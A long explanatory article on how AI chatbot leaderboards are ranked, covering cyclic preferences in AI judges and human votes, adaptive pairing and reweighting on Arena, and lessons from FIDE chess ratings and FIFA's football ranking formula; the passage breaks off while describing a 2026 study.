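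Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of the positions on average. Some of this disagreement would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, because a win rate over 805 instructions can have a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, enough to change the order of models with similar win rates. Even so, a model's exact rank against one baseline is unreliable.

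Their remedy is a round robin, in which the judge compares every model with every other. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the results for the 190 pairs into scores, counting the judge's probabilities as fractions of a win. To test whether this helped, Xu and colleagues used two measures of agreement to compare the resulting order with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of September 2024. Spearman's correlation compares the models' rank positions. Kendall's is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it can be converted into a number of pairs.

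| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin with length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. It fixed 18 of AlpacaEval's 35 disagreements with Chatbot Arena, and the round robin then fixed another four. That gain is useful, but it does not show that cycles caused the four errors, because a round robin also collects far more comparisons, which reduces noise. The round robin averages over 19 opponents, so no single opponent determines a model's rank, but it does not remove inconsistency from the judge's preferences.

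### A cheaper schedule borrowed from chess

The drawback of a round robin is its cost, since every new model has to face all the existing ones. Many chess tournaments avoid this with the Swiss system, which pairs players who have similar scores so far. Xu and colleagues adapted the idea for adding a model to a ranking:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on every instruction.
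2. Refit the Bradley-Terry scores.
3. Compare the new model with the ranked model closest to it in score, leaving out opponents it has already faced.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

A model's first result gives it a rough position, and later results refine it. A new model joining a ranking of 20 would need five opponents instead of 20, and one joining a ranking of 427 would need nine. Building the 20-model ranking from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of 190. In tests on random subsets of the 20 models, with 2,000 trials for each subset size, the shorter schedule agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as the round robin did.

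Running fewer comparisons makes cycles harder to find. A full round robin of 20 models has 171 independent loops to check, while the shorter schedule has 46. The shorter schedule also uses an adaptive pairing rule, in which pairings depend on earlier results, so a different first opponent can lead to different comparisons and slightly different scores. This is a reasonable tradeoff for an operator who wants a good approximate order from few comparisons.

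### Newer AI judges

The percentages in this experiment describe models from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges are not uniformly more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on sets of three long answers to the same question. The preferences formed a cycle in 4.7% of the testable sets for GPT-4o (the oldest of the three judges), 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because *LFQA-HP-1M* left out sets in which one answer beat both others, making the third comparison irrelevant.

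Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for inconsistency in models' choices more generally. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including which of two jokes is funnier and which of two cities has more people. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise alone could explain. The departures remained when they analysed each wording and order separately.

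The study suggests that a model may hold several consistent orders and draw on a different one each time it answers. This is Condorcet's example inside a single model, with orders in place of groups of voters. A fit that allowed several orders often predicted new choices better than a fit with one. But multiple orders cannot be the whole explanation, because in eight of the 28 combinations the fit used only one order and the choices still departed from strong transitivity. The items were also jokes, facts and moral dilemmas rather than answers from competing models, so the study is better evidence of why an AI judge might be inconsistent than of how much a leaderboard would change.

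### Cycles in human votes

None of these rates can substitute for the rate among human voters. One AI judge has the same tendencies in every comparison, while a public leaderboard collects votes from many people with different tastes and prompts. Combining their votes might cancel out individual mistakes, or it might create a cycle that isn't in any one voter's preferences.

Direct measurements are scarce because there are so few results per pair of models. The early Chatbot Arena data that Xing analysed covers 64 models but has fewer than 30 battles per possible pair, including ties. Even collecting votes on every pair may not be enough. Sun and colleagues did this for all 66 pairs of their models, but with only about 31 votes per pair, even the 60% cycle would be a borderline case.

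*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined another early set of Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4 won more than half its battles against every other model in the selection, but no complete ranking of the other models fitted all the results. However, observed win rates alone are weak evidence of a true cycle.

The best available measurement is still Xing's cyclic share of 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% expected from noise. The excess remained statistically significant when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 or 200. It was largest for coding prompts, where comparing answers well may take more attention. Xing cautions that the votes combine many prompts and voters, which can itself produce cycles, and that the platform chose which pairs to show. The result is good evidence that one score per model did not fully describe these votes, but it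 does not identify any three models that formed a cycle.

Xing also estimates the misfit, after allowing for noise, at 0.0013 bits per comparison. For evenly matched models, this is equivalent to a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate, or 15 points on the Arena scale.

### Small cycles and nearly tied models

An error of 15 points is small compared with the differences in skill between models. In Xing's data, the largest lead one model had over another was about 310 points. A user choosing between two models 200 points apart can safely ignore an error of that size. The chess results and the absence of cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates also suggest that a broad ranking usually reflects real differences in skill.

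The reply is much weaker for the top of a leaderboard. On Arena's text table in November 2026, first place led second by seven points and second led third by eight, so errors of 15 points would matter there if they were still typical. There is little reason to expect chatbots to follow the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts fewer cycles among the strongest competitors. Strong players of a game all try to win under the same rules, whereas chatbot users want different things, so one model can please some of them while another pleases the rest.

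Suppose the fitted scores of the top three models are right on average, but a cyclic component also shifts each matchup by 15 points. If it favors the lower-ranked model in each adjacent pair, the second model beats the first in 51% of battles, the third beats the second in 51%, and the first beats the third in 54%. Any cyclic component above eight points in this direction would create a cycle. None of the three would then deserve to be called the best, but users would lose little by picking any of them.

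## What chess and football learned from competitors who choose their opponents

Chess and football rankings show what happens when competitors can often choose their opponents. If Elo's formula were exactly right, the choice would make no difference to ratings on average. For example, when a top chess player, for whom the constant K is 10, plays someone rated 200 points lower, the favourite's expected score is 76%. A win therefore adds 2.4 points and a loss subtracts 7.6, so the gains and losses cancel out over many games. The same is true at any other rating gap. Competitors can gain from choosing opponents only where the expected result is wrong or the ranking doesn't use one.

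### The 400-point rule in chess

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses an expected score of 92% for a 400-point lead, slightly more than the 90.9% that the formula gives. For years it also treated every larger lead as if it were 400 points. A grandmaster with a K of 10 therefore gained at least 10 × 0.08, or 0.8 points, for any win, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains. Against an opponent 750 points lower, the rule changed the arithmetic as follows:

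| Result for the grandmaster | With the 400-point rule | With the full gap |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.8 | 0 |
| Draw | −4.2 | −5.0 |
| Loss | −9.2 | −10.0 |

One draw wipes out the gains from five wins. But with a true lead of 800 points, the grandmaster's expected score under Elo's formula is 99%, and the grandmaster would gain about 0.7 points per game on average. Normally such gains shrink as a player's rating rises, because the player's expected score rises too. Under the 400-point rule, they stayed the same however high the rating climbed.

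FIDE has changed the rule three times since 2022, according to the wordings collected in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*:

| Period | Treatment of gaps above 400 points |
|---|---|
| Until December 2021 | Counted as 400 in every game |
| January 2022 to February 2024 | Counted as 400 in one game per tournament |
| March 2024 to September 2025 | Counted as 400 in every game |
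| Since October 2025 | Counted as 400 for players below 2650, and in full for everyone else |

### Firouzja's games in December 2023

One place in the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, would go to the highest-rated player on the January 2024 rating list who had not already qualified. In December 2023, Alireza Firouzja was slightly behind Wesley So and neither had any more slow games scheduled, so Firouzja's side hastily organised a series of matches in Chartres, his home town, purely to gain him rating points. According to ChessBase's *Firouzja held to a draw by Fedorchuk, remains behind So*, he needed to win all six games.

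Firouzja won five games and drew the last. He was rated 2750 and his three opponents averaged 2497, so the 400-point rule did not apply. By Elo's formula his expected score was about 81%, which makes each win worth roughly 1.9 points. Six wins would have gained him about 11 points, and five wins and a draw about 6. A favourite can still expect to gain points from such a match if the opponents are weaker than their ratings imply, for instance because their play has declined. The formula cannot account for this, and the organiser of a private match can choose such opponents deliberately.

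On the first day of the matches, FIDE pointed out that its regulations let it refuse to rate a tournament, and asked the organisers for information. The games appear never to have been rated, as The Week in Chess' *15th Rouen Open 2023 (Games and Results)* (2023) noted from the published list, so Firouzja gained no rating points from them.

He then entered an ordinary open tournament in Rouen and won all seven games. The 400-point rule did apply there, but only once per tournament. ChessBase reported that he gained 0.8 points for beating a player rated 1686 and nothing for beating one rated 1858. The tournament put him a couple of points ahead of So, and FIDE lists him among the 2024 Candidates as the qualifier by rating.

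Crowther (2023), in *Chartres Firouzja Noel Matches 2023 (Games and Results)*, argued that events held only to help one player qualify "cannot be the way forward" and that FIDE should stop awarding places by rating. FIDE kept the rating place for the 2026 Candidates but changed its conditions, which SparkChess' *FIDE Grand Swisses and Nakamura's Path to the Candidates* quotes. The place would go to the player with the highest average rating over six monthly lists, among those who had played at least 40 rated games. Averaging makes a last-minute surge much less useful, because a player who gained 12 points in the final month would raise the six-month average by only two.

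### Nakamura's games in 2025

The 40-game condition, which set no minimum strength for opponents, created a different incentive. The Spectator reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, had a high enough rating to qualify but spent most of his time streaming and was 22 games short. In late August 2025 he entered the Louisiana State Championship, where his highest-rated rival had 2344, and won all seven games, six of which counted. He won five more at the Iowa Chess Open. *Nakamura wins tournaments in Louisiana and Iowa* (Colodro, 2025) put his total at 29 games, with 11 still to play.

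Nakamura wanted the rated games, and the points were a by-product. Eleven wins at 0.8 points each come to 8.8 points. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) lists him at 2816, matching his peak from ten years earlier.

FIDE responded by removing the 400-point rule from 1 October for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. Their wins against opponents rated 750 or more points lower now earn no rating points. But the change did not remove Nakamura's motive, since those wins still counted toward the 40 games he needed. He then played in smaller events in Canada and the United States. He reached 40 games at the Dulles Open, according to ChessBase's *Nakamura shares first place at Dulles Open*, and appears in FIDE's list of qualifiers for 2026.

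FIDE already had a rule for rapid and blitz chess that would have reduced both problems. Games are unrated when the players are 600 or more points apart and one is above 2600 (FIDE, 2024), so they cannot count towards a quota of rated games. In slow chess, the same rule would have excluded Nakamura's games in Louisiana against anyone rated below about 2200, but not a game against his 2344-rated rival. It would also have penalised strong players who simply enter their local championship.

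The commentator David Llada, quoted by Firstpost, saw no problem with a player entering whatever events were available, but said he might feel differently about events set up solely to make someone eligible. The Louisiana tournament falls in the first category and the Chartres matches in the second. The difference matters for judging the players' conduct, but a rating formula treats an easy opponent the same in an established tournament as in a private match.

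### Closed pools

Comparisons can also fail when players meet only a few opponents. If both players in a game have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. A group that plays only among itself therefore keeps the average rating it started with, however strong its players are.

Suppose two equally strong chess clubs never play each other, and new members start at 1,500 in the first and 1,800 in the second. A champion who outscores clubmates ten to one will settle about 400 points above them, which is about 1,900 in the first club and 2,200 in the second, even though the two champions are equally strong. If the champions then play each other 20 times and split the points equally, with a K of 10, the gap between them shrinks from 300 points to about 180. The other members' ratings don't change, and once the champions go back to playing clubmates, their own ratings drift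 apart again.

A closed group's average rating can also rise. If a newcomer enters at 1,500, loses 100 points to the regulars and then leaves, the regulars keep those points. A steady flow of weak newcomers can lift the regulars' ratings far above those they would earn against outside players.

The best-known example is Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia. According to Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood*, he had a United States rating of 2043 in the early 1960s, when he was also rating statistician for the state's chess federation. By 1996 his rating was 2702. On the Elo scale, that gain of 659 points implies odds of 44 to one in his favour against his younger self. According to the biography *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, his real strength was much lower, and the rating came from tournaments and matches he organised in prison against easily beaten opponents. It is hard to establish how far he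 intended to inflate his rating, since a prisoner has few other people to play, but the games would have had the same effect on it whatever his intent.

National ratings are a milder case, because many players travel and link the pools. The United States still keeps its own ratings alongside FIDE's. A 2200 rating on one list does not necessarily mean the same strength as 2200 on the other, so converting between them requires formulas. The ratings committee recommended updated formulas in 2025 (Glickman, 2025, *Ratings Committee Report*).

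### The football average that punished winning

Until 2018, FIFA, the governing body of world football, ranked national teams without any expected result. Cea, Durán and colleagues (2019), in *An analytics approach to the FIFA ranking procedure*, set out the formula it had used since 2006. Each match earned a team

P = M × I × T × C

- M was 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss.
- I was the importance of the match: 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a qualifier, 3 for the finals of a continental championship and 4 for the World Cup finals.
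- T was 200 minus the opponent's rank, with a minimum of 50. The top-ranked team counted as 200.
- C was the average strength of the two teams' continental confederations, between 0.85 and 1.

FIFA averaged these points over the matches of the past 12 months. It then added 50% of the previous year's average, 30% of the average from the year before that and 20% of the oldest year's. A team that played fewer than five matches in a year got zeros for the missing ones, but a full qualifying campaign usually included enough matches to avoid this.

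Because the ranking averaged points across matches, a team could lower its average by winning a friendly. A friendly earned at most 3 × 1 × 200 × 1 = 600 points, and in August 2014 Chile's average over the previous year was 673.61. If Chile had played ten matches in that year, beating the best team in the world in an eleventh match, a friendly, would have lowered its average to about 667.

*How Strong Are Soccer Teams?* (Kaminski, 2022) shows that a team could even fall behind the opponent it had just beaten. Suppose the Reds, ranked 20th, averaged 1,100 points over five matches in the past year and have 200 points from earlier years, for a total of 1,300. The Blues, ranked 30th, averaged 200 over five matches and have 1,050 from earlier years, for a total of 1,250. The Reds then beat the Blues in a friendly, which earns them 3 × 170 = 510 points.

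- The Reds' average for the year falls to (5 × 1,100 + 510) / 6, or about 1,002, and their total to 1,202.
- The Blues' average falls to (5 × 200 + 0) / 6, or about 167, and their total to 1,217.

The Reds drop behind because they have more to lose from a low-scoring match in the current year. (Kaminski's own calculation leaves out the factor of three for the win, which exaggerates the Reds' fall but doesn't change the outcome.)

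### How teams used it, and what it cost

FIFA used the ranking to seed the World Cup draw, which kept seeded teams apart in the group stage. When FIFA chose the seeds for 2014, Switzerland took the last seeded place with 1,138 points, two more than either the Netherlands or Italy. Over the previous year Switzerland had played three friendlies, the Netherlands five and Italy six. Cea and colleagues calculate that Chile, ranked 12th, would have been second if it had played no friendlies that year.

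Wales played no friendlies for 17 months after June 2014. It entered the world's top ten in July 2015, just in time to be among the top seeds for the 2018 qualifying draw, as The Set Pieces' *Beating the system* describes. Good results accounted for much of the rise, since Wales was also on its way to its first major tournament since 1958. Poland then played only one friendly in the year before the 2018 World Cup seeding and was a top seed, ahead of Spain. England played three friendlies and stood 13th in September 2017. According to Inside World Football's *FIFA to review ranking after report says WC seedings are being gamed*, England would have been seventh without those matches, and would have lost points even if it had won all three.

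Some teams fell in the rankings without anyone trying to exploit the formula. Tournament hosts qualify automatically, so for about two years they had little to play except friendlies. Kaminski studied 26 hosts of World Cups, European Championships and Asian Cups. He compared each host's rank just before its tournament with the average of its ranks before the qualifiers began and after their results had expired. Hosts ranked an average of 14.2 places lower just before the tournament. Russia was ranked 70th when it hosted the 2018 World Cup, the lowest of all 32 teams, and reached the quarter-finals. Playing at home probably helped Russia in the tournament, but it cannot explain the earlier fall in its ranking.

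In *How to improve a team's position in the FIFA ranking?*, Lasek, Szlavik and colleagues (2016) used simulations to work out which future matches would most improve a team's position. They combined statistical predictions of match results with the ranking formula. According to Kaminski's summary, the strategies included choosing the number of matches, picking ideal opponents, avoiding friendlies and cooperating with another team.

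Under the formula, teams could gain points by choosing their opponents and cooperating with them. In a friendly, drawing with the top-ranked team earned at most 200 points, while beating the team ranked 100th earned at least 255. If two teams met twice, two draws gave each a total M of 2, but one win apiece gave each 3. By agreeing to trade wins, both teams could raise their points from the two matches by half.

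The effect of friendlies on the ranking as a whole is less clear. Cea and colleagues built a reference ranking for the 32 teams of the 2014 World Cup by simulating a round robin among them, using a model of goals scored fitted to matches from 2009 to 2013. They compared other rankings with it by squared differences in rank, with extra weight on the top places, so that zero would be perfect agreement. The official ranking of October 2013 scored 35.6. Leaving out friendlies reduced this only to 31.3, while counting all four years equally reduced it to 27.2. Small differences mean little here, because the comparison uses one month's ranking and one simulated standard. Still, the loophole was enough to decide a seeding settled by two points, even though its effect on overall accuracy was modest.

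### What the 2018 formula changed

FIFA promised a review in September 2017, and its Council approved a new formula in June 2018. SBC News' *FIFA unveils fresh approach to international rankings* (2018) quotes FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, calling it "hopefully more fair". The new system borrows from Elo:

new rating = old rating + I × (W − E)

W is the actual result and E is the expected one. Both work as in chess, except that the formula for E has 600 in place of 400, so the same rating lead implies a smaller advantage. The match's importance, I, now ranges from 5 for the least important friendlies to 60 for the last rounds of the World Cup.

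In a friendly with an importance of 10, a team with a 300-point lead has an expected result of 0.76. It gains 2.4 points if it wins and loses 2.6 if it draws. A win can no longer lower a team's rating, and a team that doesn't play keeps its rating. On average, a correctly rated team neither gains nor loses points by playing.

Teams can still benefit from how they schedule matches. FIFA's *France on top as new ranking formula introduced* confirms that inactive teams keep their points and that older games no longer lose value. A team that suspects its rating is too high can therefore protect it by playing as little as possible. The formula also ignores home advantage. A model that Cea and colleagues estimated from more than 8,000 matches gives a home team about 65% of the points against an equally ranked visitor. Since the new formula assumes 50%, the home team would gain about 1.5 points per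 friendly, and a federation rich enough to keep inviting visitors could repeat this. The old ranking also had some influence at first, because FIFA derived the starting ratings from it.

### Who does the choosing on an AI leaderboard

On Arena the platform draws the pairs, so AI developers lack the most direct way that Nakamura and the Welsh football association could influence their results. Google or Anthropic can't schedule a month of battles against the small models of 2023, which would be the equivalent of Nakamura entering the Louisiana State Championship. Nor can a developer protect a high score by refusing to face a particular rival.

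Developers do choose what to enter and when. They can wait until a model is ready, much as Wales timed its fixtures around a draw, and they can test several unreleased versions before deciding which to launch. Testing several versions is closer to what Firouzja did in December than to what Nakamura did in the autumn, because Firouzja could try a second event after the first had failed.

The platform now chooses the opponents, and its choices can have just as large an effect when nobody intends one, as the football hosts discovered. The Bradley-Terry fit avoids FIFA's old mistake because it accounts for each opponent's strength, and a win never lowers the winner's score. It also handles separate pools better than Elo's updates do. In the two-club example, it would use the champions' 20 games to move one whole club relative to the other. But those games would be the only evidence for the size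 of the move, so the estimate would have a standard error of nearly 80 points. Like FIDE's table, the fit also relies on expected results that may be wrong for particular pairs. When they are wrong, a model's score depends partly on how often the platform happened to choose those pairs.

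## Checking how the pairing rule shapes the scores

A pairing rule can cause two separate problems. When no set of Bradley-Terry strengths fits the true win rates, even a fixed rule can influence the fitted scores, and collecting more votes does not remove that influence. When the rule responds to earlier votes, the usual confidence intervals can be wrong even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, because they assume that the platform chose the pairs without using earlier results.

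### Three pairing rules, three winners

In the 60% cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three models score the same if every pair meets equally often. Suppose instead that in 1,000 battles, A and B meet 800 times and the other two pairs meet 100 times each.

- A wins 480 battles against B and 40 against C, or 520 out of 900.
- B wins 320 against A and 60 against C, or 380 out of 900.
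- C wins 60 against A and 40 against B, or 100 out of 200.

The plain fit matches these totals by putting A about 29 points above C, and C about 29 points above B. A's 58-point lead over B predicts 466 wins in their 800 battles, and its 29-point lead over C predicts 54 wins in 100, which adds up to the 520 that A won. A small error in the predicted win rate for the common pair, A and B, offsets a large error for a rare pair, A and C. The fit ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, although C wins 60% of their battles.

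Moving the extra battles to another pair makes another model the winner:

| Pair that meets eight times as often | First (+29) | Second (0) | Third (−29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | B |
| B and C | B | A | C |
| C and A | C | B | A |

The users and their preferences are the same in all three rows. Ten million votes would give the same three rankings as ten thousand, only with narrower intervals.

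The gaps persist with a smaller imbalance or a much weaker cycle. If A and B meet only twice as often as the other pairs, the gaps are still 14 points each. Xing's estimate for early Chatbot Arena votes implied typical errors of about two percentage points, which is closer to a 52% cycle. With eight-to-one pairing, a 52% cycle produces gaps of about six points. For comparison, seven points separated first place from second on Arena's text table in November 2026.

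### Favouring a model rather than a pair

Platforms are more likely to favour particular models than particular pairs. Suppose A is popular, so the platform makes it three times as likely to be drawn as B or C. A then meets each of the others three times as often as they meet each other. The fit puts C first, 28 points above A, with B another 28 points below. A's extra exposure helps C because C beats A. If the platform then favoured C as the new leader, a fit to only the votes collected under that rule would put B first.

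Without a cycle, favouring models does less harm. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, consider rules that give each model a popularity q and draw each pair in proportion to the product of its two popularities. For model i, the plain fit then satisfies

sum over j of q_j × (true win rate of i against j) = sum over j of q_j × (predicted win rate of i against j)

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of model i's score for every model. The fit therefore ranks the models by their average win rate against an opponent drawn by popularity, counting a model's match against itself as a tie. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better model never has the lower average, so the order is correct whichever models the platform favours, although the gaps between the scores can still change.

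This result does not cover a rule that matches models of similar strength, and Arena's pairings look closer to that. In 1.5 million battles among 129 models, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' strengths, close to the 0.40 they found in online chess. Independent draws from a fixed set of models would give a correlation near zero. Timing may explain part of the correlation, since models available in the same month tend to be similarly good.

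### How Arena has chosen its pairs

Arena's rule has changed several times. In its 2024 paper on the platform, LMSYS reported concentrating votes on pairs with similar performance, because their order was the most uncertain. It also described an adaptive rule, which draws each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

chance of drawing the pair ∝ √(S/n) − √(S/(n + 1))

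Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and S measures how variable those votes are. If S is simply p(1 − p) for a win rate of p, a pair with 100 votes is eight times as likely to be drawn as an equally close pair with 400. A pair that splits 90 to 10 is 60% as likely to be drawn as an even pair with the same number of votes. The preference for pairs with fewer votes is stronger than the preference for close pairs, so the rule comes close to equal pairing even though it is adaptive. In the long run, even pairs get only about 23% more votes than 90–10 pairs.

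The platform does not seem to have used it for long, if at all. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit led by researchers at the AI developer Cohere, found no evidence of the rule in operation. They measured a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles in which it appeared, and recorded the highest rate that any model from each company reached between January and March 2025:

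| Company | Highest daily sampling rate |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

If the platform drew models by popularity and these rates applied on the same day, two models at 34% would meet more than a hundred times as often as two models at 3.3%. But these rates are peaks rather than averages, and they come from a sample of about 5,800 battles. That is roughly 64 battles a day if they were collected evenly, so chance alone would push some daily rates well above their usual level. A company with many models also has more chances to record a high peak.

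Arena replied that it does show the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of these models. This is reasonable for a free chat service, since few users want to spend their time comparing weak models, but it means the platform chooses pairs partly for reasons unrelated to measuring models accurately.

On 23 July 2025, Arena announced an "improved reweighting scheme" that gives less weight to battles that appear more often. It said battle counts are uneven because new models have had little time to collect votes and retired models can't collect any more. A version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of when the platform departs from equal sampling. The current policy omits that example,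 so it no longer shows which models Arena samples more often.

### Weighting votes by the chance of their pair

Reweighting is a standard method from survey statistics. If a survey is ten times as likely to reach people in one group as in another, the analyst counts each answer from the second group ten times as heavily. On a leaderboard, the analyst gives each vote a weight of 1/P, where P is the probability that the platform draws that pair of models.

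In T battles, the pair should appear about T × P times. Its votes then have a total weight of

T × P × (1/P) = T

The P cancels, so every pair has the same total weight no matter how often its models met. LMSYS had already included this weighting in its 2024 score formula, and said the aim was to count all pairs equally.

In the example with eight-to-one pairing, the platform draws A and B with probability 0.8 and each other pair with probability 0.1. Votes on A and B therefore get a weight of 1.25, and all other votes get a weight of 10. A's 480 wins over B now count as 600, and its 40 wins over C count as 400, so A has 1,000 weighted wins out of 2,000. B and C have the same total, so all three models score the same, as they would with equal pairing.

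Comparing the weighted and plain fits is a useful check on the Bradley-Terry model. If the model were right, both fits would estimate the same scores and differ only by noise. In the example, A's lead over B is 58 points in the plain fit and zero in the weighted one. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of that difference would be only about 13 points if the model were right, so the gap is strong evidence of misspecification. Operators can run this check on votes they already have. A small difference is less informative, because under some kinds of misfit the scores barely change when the weights do.

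Reweighting makes the scores less precise. The weighted fit relies heavily on the 200 votes from the rare pairs, which raises the standard error of A's lead over B from about 12 points to about 18. With the same 1,000 votes spread equally across the pairs, the standard error would have been about 15. Arena saw wider intervals and more ties when it introduced its scheme, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model. Extreme weights reduce precision further. A vote on a pair with a one-in-10,000 chance of selection counts a thousand times as much as a vote on a pair with a one-in-ten chance. A platform can cap the weights to limit the noise, but the capped fit no longer counts all pairs equally, so the platform should say whether it uses a cap.

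### Testing the claim that the scores are unbiased

Arena's scores are unbiased, at least in large samples, as estimates of the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when all pairs count equally. This requires that every pair has some chance of meeting and that the weights reflect the real chances. Arena's policy omits these conditions and is therefore too strong when it states that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

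Pairs that never meet are the clearest exception, because reweighting can't replace missing votes. Suppose Arena retired C before B arrived, so A has faced both but B and C have never met. The fit puts C 70 points above A and A 70 points above B. It therefore predicts that C would beat B 69% of the time, but in the 60% cycle B beats C 60% of the time. Reweighting the two observed pairs doesn't change the scores, because the fit already matches both win rates exactly.

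The same thing can happen without a cycle. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five competitors, numbered from strongest to weakest, whose win rates satisfy strong transitivity. Only four pairs meet, all equally often:

| Pair | Win rate of the stronger | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 798 |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 147 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 7 |
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 798 |

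In the fit, competitor 2 is 147 points above competitor 4, who is seven points above competitor 5. Competitor 2 is therefore 154 points above competitor 5, while competitor 3 is 798 points above competitor 5. The 644-point gap between competitors 3 and 2 implies that competitor 3 would win 98% of their battles, but competitor 2 actually wins 60% of them.

The confidence intervals do not reveal the problem. In a simulation with 10,000 battles, the 90% intervals put competitor 2 about 125 to 203 points above competitor 5, and competitor 3 about 726 to 813 points above competitor 5. A test for misfit would not detect it either, because the comparisons form no loop. The win rates are deliberately extreme, and a real leaderboard is much better connected, but a newly added model that has faced only a few opponents could have a milder version of the same problem.

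Missing pairs can distort the ranking even when the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models, with outcomes that followed the formula exactly. The fit recovered the true order when all the models could face each other, but misplaced four of the seven when the simulation restricted the pairings. This error comes from a shortage of evidence linking the models, which more cross-group battles would fix.

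Arena's rules prevent some pairs of models from meeting. Two unreleased models never face each other, and a model that Arena has retired from battles cannot face models added later. In August 2025, Arena explained that its score calculation still includes battles against models no longer on the leaderboard, because those battles contain information about the models that remain. This is sensible if one score per model fits the results well, but otherwise a current model's score depends partly on which former opponents it faced.

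Equal weight for all pairs may also not be the right target. If every pair on a table of 427 models had met and counted equally, a top-ten model's battles against the other nine would make up about 2% of the weight behind its score (9 of 426 opponents). The rest would come from weaker and mostly older models. Someone choosing among the leaders has little interest in how well each of them beats a small model from 2023. A separate fit to battles among the top ten or twenty, with equal weight for each of those pairs, would compare the leaders more directly.

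Finally, reweighting leaves real cycles in place, so the three equal scores in the worked example are still wrong about every pair.

### Why Elo can predict well and still rank badly

Tang and colleagues also tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. For Arena, the first version of their test found no misfit, but a second version, designed for competitors with many games, gave a p-value of 0.001. A further version, which allows for adaptive pairing, rejected the model even more firmly.

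They then asked each rating method to predict every result before it happened. Besides Elo, they tried a method that gives each competitor several numbers, so that it can represent cycles, and a method that simply tracks the win rate of every pair. On their measure of error, where a coin toss scores 0.693 and lower is better, the results for Arena were:

- Elo scored 0.6607.
- The method with several numbers per model scored 0.6611.
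- The separate win rates scored 0.6619.

The more flexible methods gained nothing. Tang and colleagues explain such results by splitting the total error into the misfit that would remain even with the best possible ratings and the extra error from learning those ratings from the votes. Elo has more misfit but learns faster, because it estimates only one number per competitor. They show that, with N competitors and T games, Elo's average learning error shrinks at least as fast as √(N/T). This holds even if competitors change or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, provided that the size of the updates shrinks suitably over time.

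Most of the games had too few results per player for the flexible methods to match single scores. Arena's models had about 23,000 battles each, so a shortage of votes is a less convincing explanation there. Even in hindsight, the method that can represent cycles fitted Arena's votes hardly any better than single scores did. This agrees with Xing's finding that the misfit is real but small, and it makes large distortions across the whole Arena ranking unlikely.

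Elo's learning guarantee applies only to the pairs that users saw. It compares Elo's predictions with the best single scores for those battles, so a method can do well by this measure and still be badly wrong about pairs that rarely meet. In the five-competitor example, the fit predicts all four observed pairs perfectly but reverses second and third place.

### When earlier votes decide the next pair

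Adaptive pairing adds a problem of its own. Suppose a platform compares a new model with an equally good rival. The platform shows the pair a second time with probability 90% if the new model wins the first battle and 10% if it loses.

After a first win, the new model's expected win rate is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 100%, or 77.5%. After a first loss, it is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2.5%. The average is 40%, although the true win rate is 50%. This happens because the model usually gets a second battle after a win, which tends to bring its win rate back down, but usually doesn't get one after a loss.

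Weighting each vote by the inverse of its probability of being collected removes this bias. The first vote gets a weight of 1, and the second gets 1/0.9 or 1/0.1. Dividing the weighted wins by two, the number of rounds, gives an estimate that averages exactly 50%. The weight must use the probability at the time of the draw, so the platform must record that probability with every vote. Weighting by how often the pair appeared in total, which is how Arena's changelog describes its scheme, would balance this pair against others but leave its own win rate at 40%. The bias fades as votes accumulate, so it matters most for new models.

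Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, measured how badly the intervals can fail. They used about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten models, and had a separate AI model score the answers in place of human voters. They targeted the same equal-weight fit as Arena.

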